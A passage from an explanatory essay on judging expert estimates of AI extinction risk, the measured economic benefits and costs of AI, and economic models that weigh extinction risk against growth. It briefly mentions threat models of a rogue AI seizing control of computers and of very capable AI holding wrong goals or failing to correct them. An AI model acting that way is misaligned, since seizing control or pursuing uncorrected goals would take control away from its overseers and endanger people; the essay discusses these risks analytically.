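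Prospect is right that building a system doesn't qualify someone to predict everything that will follow from it. But insiders know things outsiders don't, including what their unreleased models have done. It helps to ask who knows most about each part of the problem.

| Question | Likely experts | What they may know little about |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers make very capable AI systems stay within set limits? | Machine-learning and safety researchers | How governments and companies will respond to failures |
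| Could a rogue system take over important computers and keep control of them? | Computer security specialists | What future AI systems will be able to do |
| How fast will businesses hand over work and decisions to AI? | Economists | Whether the systems can be controlled |
| How should evidence on all these points be turned into a probability? | Forecasters | Technical details, and events with no precedent |

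Hubinger's opinion on control deserves a lot more weight than Huang's or Pinker's. But his 10% estimate for extinction also depends on the other three questions, where he has no special expertise. Similarly, a superforecaster may give 0.38% without knowing how hard the control problem is, so that estimate also depends on a question outside their expertise.

### Interests in both directions

A novice can often find out who pays an expert even if she can't follow the expert's work. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to test more promising drugs, which could explain some of the difference, but a reader would still be right to be wary of a favorable report from a drug's maker.

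Huang is in a similar position. A long pause in AI development would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, so his reassurances should persuade people less than they would if he had no financial stake.

It's harder to tell whether AI companies gain or lose from warnings about extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, suspects that someone benefits from the hype when insiders give such warnings, because it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as a scam that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings of September 2026 would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to prepare to sell shares to the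 public. This seems more convincing than Shendruk's suspicion for those warnings, but it's less convincing for the general message that AI will soon be enormously powerful, which could attract investors as well as frighten them.

An employee's interests can also differ from the company's. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't make their warnings false.

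Many attempts to identify conflicts of interest look at only one side. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI, and explains that the mark isn't an accusation of dishonesty. That rule leaves out Hubinger, because he is an employee, and Soares, whose institute would have much less to do if AI turned out to be safe. Even Richard Hanania's essay on what outsiders should make of p(doom) has a sponsor, which he disclosed at the top. The sponsor, Mechanize, was offering software engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year.

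Who chooses to work in a field may affect its balance of opinion more than money does. Safety work attracts people who are already worried about AI, while other jobs at AI companies tend to be filled by people who are less worried, because those who find the risk intolerable leave, as Coxon did, or never apply.

Hardwig thinks questions about motives are more useful to laypeople than to experts. Experts can test each other's arguments directly, while a layperson has to rely on the speaker. A motive weakens someone's testimony, but it isn't evidence for the opposite view. A reader who discounts Huang because his company sells chips, and safety researchers because of their careers, has less reason to believe either side and still doesn't know how large the risk is.

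### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence a novice can get, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Today only someone with astronomical knowledge can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If an astronomer has been right about many eclipses, people can trust her about the next one without learning how she predicts them.

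Nobody will be able to check a prediction of extinction this way, but people can check predictions about AI's progress. Alexander criticizes Pinker's record, saying that since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker seems to have found it implausible at each stage that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Matthews makes a similar criticism of himself in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*. In a 2015 Vox article, he warned that speculation about AI risk was distracting the effective altruism movement. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

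According to Matthews, the early believers were all open to AI becoming hugely important, but they didn't share a particular forecast. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about how capable AI will become, but a person can be right about a technology's power and wrong that it will kill everyone. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's statements to bring up. A fair comparison would need a full list of both men's predictions, including the ones that proved wrong.

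On the other side, Shendruk writes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That record is a fair warning about how easily people believe such predictions. But anyone alive to check would find that every past prediction of human extinction had failed, however high the risk had been.

### Deferring less

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that an expert's say-so is worth much in general. He cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. Shendruk takes a similar view of AI, claiming that experts' guesses about extinction are no better than "yours or mine". She cites a warning from Grace and colleagues that AI researchers don't seem to be accurate forecasters.

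AI researchers could be poor forecasters and still be better than the public. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters easily beat the public on the questions that could be scored. Also, if everyone is equally ignorant, a reader's feeling that the risk is close to zero is no more reliable than Hubinger's estimate of 10%.

Mizrahi's argument concerns judgments under uncertainty, which describes p(doom) very well. But AI researchers also know many things that are far less uncertain. A non-expert has good reason to defer to them about what a model did in a test or why a safety method failed, but much less reason to defer to them about p(doom).

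*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, accepts that novices have very little chance of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but also doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgment. With AI, that pessimism looks about half right. Goldman's tests help with some parts of the problem, such as deciding whom to ask about control, but they don't identify one person or group whose p(doom) a novice should adopt.

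### Hanania and Sumner on a divided field

Hanania's September 2026 essay is about this problem and starts from an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how an outsider might assess p(doom). Hanania thinks people can generally trust experts when there is a consensus, but he doesn't find one here. In a chart he found in Sumner's article, experts in 2022 put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Their answers were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%.

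A perfectly even spread of this kind would have a median of 3.2% and a mean of 14.5%, a gap much like the one in the 2023 survey.

Hanania's rule is sensible, but it doesn't help much when experts disagree. A non-expert can still look for a weaker claim that most of them accept. About two-thirds of the answers on such a chart would be 1% or higher, so she could say that most of these experts don't consider the risk negligible. To get a single number, she has to choose how to combine their answers.

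### Four estimates and three averages

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Four of the medians from earlier can serve as an example: 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 25% from the concerned participants at the start of the 2023 debate with skeptics.

The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by four, or 8.3%. The median is halfway between the two middle figures, or 4%. The third rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To get the geometric mean of the odds, multiply the four odds together, take the fourth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

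(0.0038 × 0.0309 × 0.0526 × 0.3333)^(1/4) = 0.038, which is a probability of about 3.7%

The next table shows how each rule responds when one group becomes more extreme.

| Rule | The four estimates | If 25% were 95% | If 0.38% were 0.0038% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.3% | 25.8% | 8.3% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 9.4% | 1.2% |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if a person thinks one of the four groups has the right probability but has no idea which. She gives each group a one-in-four chance of being right, so her overall probability is the mean of their estimates. The mean is very sensitive to high estimates and barely sensitive to very low ones, as the last column shows. This can be a strength, since a small chance that the most worried group is right may account for much of the danger.

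The median is better if some answers may be careless, misunderstood or exaggerated for effect, though it gives no extra weight to a well-reasoned extreme answer.

The geometric mean of the odds suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, since it treats the distance from 0.1% to 1% as about the same as the distance from 1% to 10%. Also, if everyone learns something that should double their odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the arithmetic mean can give different results depending on whether people pool their estimates before or after learning it. But a single estimate of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, however high the other estimates are.

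Choosing whom to include can matter as much as choosing the rule for combining estimates. The 25% estimate came from one side of a debate, and the skeptics on the other side began at 0.1%. Including the skeptics' estimate lowers the arithmetic mean to 6.7%, the median to 3% and the geometric result to 1.8%. Goldman's point about followers also applies here, because the concerned group and the tournament's experts both came partly from the effective altruism community. Giving each group a full vote may therefore count some of the same influences twice.

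Shendruk objects that pooling estimates turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She's right that averaging can't add evidence that the original estimates lack. But it can still correct for one person's unusual optimism or pessimism, as long as everyone was answering the same question.

The four groups answered different questions, and in different years. The tournament's figures cover only extinction. The survey's figure also covers permanent disempowerment, mostly with no date set, and the debate's also covers a million-year collapse. The 8.3%, 4% and 3.7% therefore show how the rules work, but none is the probability of any one event.

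### Putting estimates on one time scale

Different dates are easier to deal with than different events. If the risk is the same every year, a probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to this yearly risk:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

A 10% risk over ten years equals a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(0.1), or about 1.05%. It is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years.

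| Estimate | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.005% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | 2022 to 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 5% (the version with a time limit) | 100 years | 0.05% |
| Concerned participants, 25% | 2023 to 2100 | 0.37% |
| Hubinger, 10% | Ten years | 1.05% |

Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but more than 200 times as high when both are converted to yearly risk. It is lower than the concerned participants' 25%, but nearly three times as high per year. A wrong date can therefore distort the comparison a good deal. Shendruk applies Hubinger's 10% to the period up to 2030, which would raise the yearly risk to about 2.4% even if she means the end of that year.

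The conversion is only for comparing estimates, because few of these people think the risk is the same every year. If Hubinger's 1.05% a year continued until 2100, the total would be about 54%, but he has not made that forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s may think that most of the danger falls in a few years and that the risk will be much lower once people get through them safely.

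### What forecasts assume about governments

Even forecasters who agree completely about the technology may give different probabilities, because some expect governments to regulate AI and others don't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will bring in strict rules. She puts the risk at 0.5% with the rules and 10% without them. Her overall forecast is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

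A newspaper would report only the 2.4%, but a minister deciding whether to support the rules needs the other two figures, which imply that the rules would cut the risk by 9.5 percentage points. A high forecast can mislead too, if the forecaster assumes that nobody will act. Before comparing two forecasts, a non-expert should try to find out what each forecaster expects governments to do, although forecasters often don't explain this.

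### A range for non-experts

A non-expert could reasonably put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4% to 25%. The low end is the superforecasters' estimate for extinction alone, so it should be somewhat higher for all existential catastrophes. They also made that forecast before AI advanced faster than they expected. The high end comes from people the organizers recruited because they were worried about AI.

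Some people give estimates well outside this range, from the skeptics' 0.1% to Yudkowsky's more than 95%, and one of them may understand the problem best. Goldman's tests give a novice no strong reason to pick any of them over the rest. Someone who gives less weight to groups chosen for their strong views might narrow the range to 1–10%, but she would be relying on her own judgment about whom to trust.

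## Measured benefits and costs of AI for economies and individuals

A pause in AI development or a new safety law could delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. Other benefits are already here, such as programmers finishing more work and chatbots giving useful advice. Some are expected from today's systems once more businesses have learned to use them. The most ambitious, such as AI doing years of scientific research in days, depend on systems far more capable than any that exist now. Public debate often fails to separate these kinds of benefits, so people use evidence about chatbots to support hopes about superintelligence.

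### More code, but not much more software

Researchers know most about AI's effects on programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

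Developers chose for themselves when to adopt these tools, so adopters might have been busier people to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately by the time of the study. These are the combined effects of adopting all three generations:

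| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Releases are the closest of these to something a customer would notice, but even they may not have helped customers much. The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps appeared faster in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts more than a million public instruction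 files for coding agents on GitHub, but it also can't establish how much more usable software exists as a result.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The study covers 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and its estimates are based on the 564 who were active for at least three months.

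Pull requests per active developer at the company did double, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026 (2.09 times as many), but other things also changed over those months. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, which is plausible, but the range of estimates leaves the size of the effect uncertain even with two years of detailed records.

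As output rose, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, though this measure would miss hidden defects. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Because the company put no limits on AI use, He and colleagues regard their results as "an upper bound" rather than a typical case.

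Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that the 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks if they had an AI assistant, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. A smaller trial that Demirer and colleagues mention found that experienced developers were 19% less productive with AI. All four trials used older tools, so they are better evidence that results vary between settings than of how AI affects programmers now.

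### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues use "weak links" to explain why programmers who write many times more code with AI release only 30% more software. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and launch the product, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work to go with it, and higher values mean that the code can replace more of that work. The study's estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human work matter equally and both start at 1, the standard formula for output is

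output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Only more human work, or AI that can do the human part as well, would raise output further. The equal weights are invented for the example, but the ceiling doesn't depend on them being exactly equal.

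The gains are smaller again for a whole economy than for one industry. If AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 5% of the economy, the total saving is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. If businesses take ten years to adopt the technology, that adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to notice amid normal yearly variation.

New technologies can also take decades to make economies more productive. Economists often cite electricity and personal computers, which businesses first had to reorganize around. The economist Alex Imas believes this delay may be ending for AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he first wrote that the gains found in individual studies weren't visible in national statistics, then changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. He adds that the evidence isn't conclusive. National productivity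 can rise for many reasons, and there is no United States without AI to compare it with.

### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several earlier estimates. The best-known skeptic is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that most tasks AI could affect were either of little value or too hard to automate reliably. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also gave a cautious estimate in 2025, while the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expected considerably larger economic effects.

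| Estimate | Effect of AI as published | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year on productivity growth | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and output 1.5% higher by 2035 | 1.5% |
| OECD, for countries that use AI most | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year on labor productivity growth | 4% to 14% |

The three estimates measure slightly different things, but the highest is about twenty times the lowest. Acemoglu made his before agents could write most of a company's code, so it is less useful for judging AI in 2026 than for understanding how he thinks new technology spreads.

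Karger's team surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2% over the next several years. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years, but the respondents may have had other reasons for optimism.

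Most of these people weren't skeptical about the technology. The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. That would be high for a rich country, but the United States grew that fast over the ten years to 2001.

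The single figure for this scenario leaves out how unsure the economists were. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey. Their reasons for being unsure included shortages of energy and chips, war, and existential risk from AI itself. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The two sides in the 2023 debate about existential risk had disagreed in much the same way.

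Some economists think all of these figures are far too low. If AI could do both ordinary work and research, it could speed up the discoveries that improve the next AI systems, and growth might keep accelerating. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of such "explosive growth" by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labor. Like many p(doom) figures, this estimate is a conditional personal judgment.

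Faster growth wouldn't necessarily be good for most people, so total output alone can't show whether individuals would be better off. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for around half the fall, or 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth. The economist Anton Korinek has modeled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

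### What chatbots are worth to their users

Gross domestic product can also leave out benefits. It counts goods and services mainly at their prices, so a free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon adds almost nothing to it. Economists measure this kind of benefit with consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she actually pays. If she would pay up to $30 a month for a tool that costs $20, her monthly surplus is $10, or $30 if the tool is free.

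People find it hard to say what they would pay for something they already have. So in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a random amount between $1 and $500. The proportion who refuse at each amount shows how much the tools are worth to different users.

In March 2026, based on about 1,900 responses, the mean was $124.50 a month. The total for the United States is then

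$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, a little over half a percent of US output. That is a substantial benefit for a product that was almost unknown four years earlier, though far short of the transformation that AI companies predict.

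Most users valued chatbots at far less than the average. The median in March 2026 was $11.40, so half of users would have given up chatbots for a month for that amount or less. In figures that Collis presented for an earlier estimate, 44% of users would have done so for $1, and 12% would have refused $400. If every user valued the tools at the March median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right number for calculating a total, because the people who benefit most should count, but the $172 billion therefore depends heavily on a minority of users who value chatbots highly.

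The $172 billion estimate also depends on survey respondents' answers to a hypothetical question, since nobody actually had to give up a chatbot. People who fill in online surveys may use AI more than other users do, which would push the estimate up. The researchers capped each person's answer at $500, even for the 12% who refused that much, which pushes the estimate down. They also left out harms such as addiction and the loss of skills, so the figure doesn't measure AI's overall effect on people.

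### Medicine and teaching

The benefits people care about most are probably better health and better education for their children, but the results for programmers are a poor guide to either. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their numbers may not apply elsewhere. Researchers have begun to test other uses. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that randomized trials, natural experiments and large surveys now cover a range of areas, including education.

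The gap between code and releases suggests checking whether such trials measure final results or only the work done. A hospital might find that AI lets its doctors read scans twice as fast, but patients benefit only if they get treatment sooner or the doctors catch more disease. A student with an AI tutor may hand in better homework because the tutor did part of it. A fair test would give her an exam without AI some weeks later and compare her with similar students who hadn't used the tutor. A non-expert who reads that AI "improves" medicine or teaching can ask whether the researchers measured patients' health and students' learning, or only how quickly people worked, and what the comparison group had. An AI tutor may be much better than no help at all and still worse than a human teacher.

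### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm to individuals comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

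The 19% gap arose because companies hired fewer young workers, not because they fired them at a higher rate, so most of the people harmed were never hired. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and pay didn't fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work.

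AI would explain this pattern well, but other explanations fit too. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think remote work is a large part of the cause. Young employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, which is harder from home, so a company that goes remote has a reason to hire experienced people instead. The jobs that AI can affect, such as programming and consulting, are largely the ones that people can do from home.

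*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

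The timing supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In a working paper, the economist Joshua Mask also blames remote work and finds no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

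Brynjolfsson's team tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The next table compares employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, so its figures differ a little from the 19%.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
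| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | 8.0 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap, while education explains about half. The last figure isn't statistically significant, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points to slightly below zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college. They describe their results as early indicators and not proof that AI caused the fall.

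The two teams measured different outcomes, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on work in general. It seems fairly safe to say that young people in these occupations are having a harder time and that AI is one of several possible causes, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

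Even so, a reader can compare this harm with the benefit to chatbot users in dollars. A graduate who spends an extra six months looking for a job that pays $40,000 a year would lose $20,000. At the median value of $11.40 a month, about 146 chatbot users would together gain that much in a year. At the mean of $124.50, it would take about 13. But adding up dollars treats other people's gains as if they made up for her loss, which they do only if someone compensates her.

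### Measured benefits and promised ones

An important advantage of this evidence over the evidence on existential risk is that it describes things that have happened. Researchers can count releases and payrolls, compare them with what happened to similar people, and find out when they are wrong. Imas revised his view within months because new data came in, which won't happen with estimates of extinction risk.

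Some claims about AI's benefits are no more reliable than some claims about its dangers. The benefits measured so far are mostly modest, and claims of enormous benefits are forecasts about the same unbuilt systems that worry Hubinger and Hinton. There is no past experience with an AI that could cure most cancers or one that could take over the world, so estimates of either rest on personal judgment.

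A person should therefore apply the same standard of evidence to AI's predicted risks and benefits. If she dismisses a 10% risk of extinction because someone made the number up, she can't also count the loss of a future cure for cancer against a pause in AI development, unless she has better evidence for the cure. The two predictions do differ somewhat, because people have invented many useful medicines and have never gone extinct. But that record is better evidence that medicine will keep improving, with or without superintelligence, than it is for any particular promise about AI.

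The forecasts also suggest that the largest benefits and the largest risks would occur together. Economists raised their growth forecast from 2.5% to 3.5% under the rapid scenario. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to assume a similar scenario, the panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled.

### What a slower pace would delay

If frontier development slowed, people would keep the coding agents and chatbots they already use, unless the law also restricted their use. Businesses could continue learning to use them, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the estimated gain came with practice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the value of chatbots per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so their total value grew over those months because of new users rather than better models.

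Some near-term gains would come later, though. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by 40%, that adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to 140%, and that the effects grew around the time of major model releases. Without newer models, programmers would have missed most of that increase. It is hard to say how much of the next few years' improvement depends on new models. The researchers could not separate the effect of model releases from the effect of practice. An invented release date they tested seemed to raise output as much as the real ones did.

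The benefits that depend on far more capable AI are the ones a slowdown would delay most. For a rough idea of the economic cost, suppose that rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, and a pause postpones it by five years. The economy misses five years of the extra growth:

(1.035 ÷ 1.025)⁵ = 1.05

Afterwards, output would be about 5% lower each year than without the pause. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of arriving by 2030, so if a pause affected nothing else, the expected loss would be 0.14 × 5%, or about 0.7% of output. This estimate would be much larger for someone who expects explosive growth and smaller for someone who agrees with Acemoglu.

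The 0.7% figure measures only output. It leaves out the harm to people whose illnesses a far more capable AI might have cured during those five years, and the benefit to workers who would have had five more years before such systems could compete for their jobs.

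## Economic models that price extinction risk against growth

Economists put a dollar value on small changes in the risk of death, which lets them compare a chance of dying with a loss of 0.7% of output. A few have used that value to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and how much they should spend to reduce that risk.

### The value of a statistical life

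Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that lowers their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. On average the measure prevents one death, and together they would pay $10 million for it. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports that US agencies use about that figure or more when they write safety rules.

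The term "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the figure describes what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a person. It stops making sense for large reductions. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans would be worth about 118 years of national output, which nobody could pay.

When a car crash kills someone, her family and country carry on, but extinction would leave no survivors and no future generations. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to treat the loss of everyone as the sum of the losses of each person. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and if they are right, his models allow too much risk. The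 $10 million figure is best read as what people now alive would pay for their own survival.

### When to stop running a dangerous AI

In his first paper on the subject, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones models an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. He made up the 1% for illustration. Society decides how many years to run the AI, and if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption forever.

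A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. That is roughly six times average consumption, which Jones puts at $40,000. The value of life in his model therefore starts at 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of life < growth

At the start, yearly risk times the value of life is 1% × 6, or 6%. This is less than the 10% growth rate, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, they will give up more consumption for each year of life, so the value of life rises. Once it reaches 10, the product equals the growth rate and society should stop. In general, society should stop when the value of life reaches growth divided by yearly risk.

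If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would start at 12%, and society should never switch the AI on. Both 1% and 2% are well within the range of expert disagreement.

### Curvature

The time it takes for the value of life to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number often written as gamma.

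When gamma is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year improves a life as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000, and this continues without limit. When gamma is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and an average American life today scores 6 out of a possible 7 on Jones's scale. Even infinite wealth would therefore make that life only one-sixth better.

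If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of life is 6 + ln(*c*) under log utility and 7*c* − 1 when gamma is 2. Setting each equal to 10 gives the first two rows below, which match Jones's published results.

| Gamma | Consumption when society stops | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
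| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The total risk in the first row is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%. So with log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, roughly the gap between the United States today and the poorest countries.

Under log utility, a lower yearly risk can, oddly, lead to a higher total risk. If the yearly risk fell to 0.5%, the stopping point would rise to 20, society would run the AI for 140 years, and the total risk would go up to 50%.

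### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society can adopt an AI that may kill everyone at once. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones asks how large the risk can be before people should refuse the AI.

When gamma is 2, the value of the future in this model is

7 ÷ *r* − 1 ÷ (*r* + growth)

where *r* is the rate at which future years lose weight. Jones sets *r* at 2%, half of it because 1% of people die each year. The future is then worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the largest acceptable risk is

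1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

An AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would raise this only to 7.1%.

But if the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, *r* falls to 1.5%, the future with AI is worth 458, and the largest acceptable risk rises to 29%. In this model, extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

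The 29% figure depends on a very optimistic assumption about medicine. It also depends on Jones's pessimistic assumption that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary research would have lengthened lives anyway, only the additional gain would be due to AI.

In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less extinction risk if AI brings no medical gains. When he gives the distant future more weight and assumes infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, however, it rises to 91%. With a constant birth rate, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, so the rewards of success become enormous. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. That follows if only the total number of years lived matters, but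 many people would reject a coin toss between longer lives and extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a separate model of the trade-off between extinction risk and longer lives.

### Much lower limits from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth could speed up to 20 or 30% a year only if such AI also took over the most important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals and fail to correct them as the world changes. In their notation,

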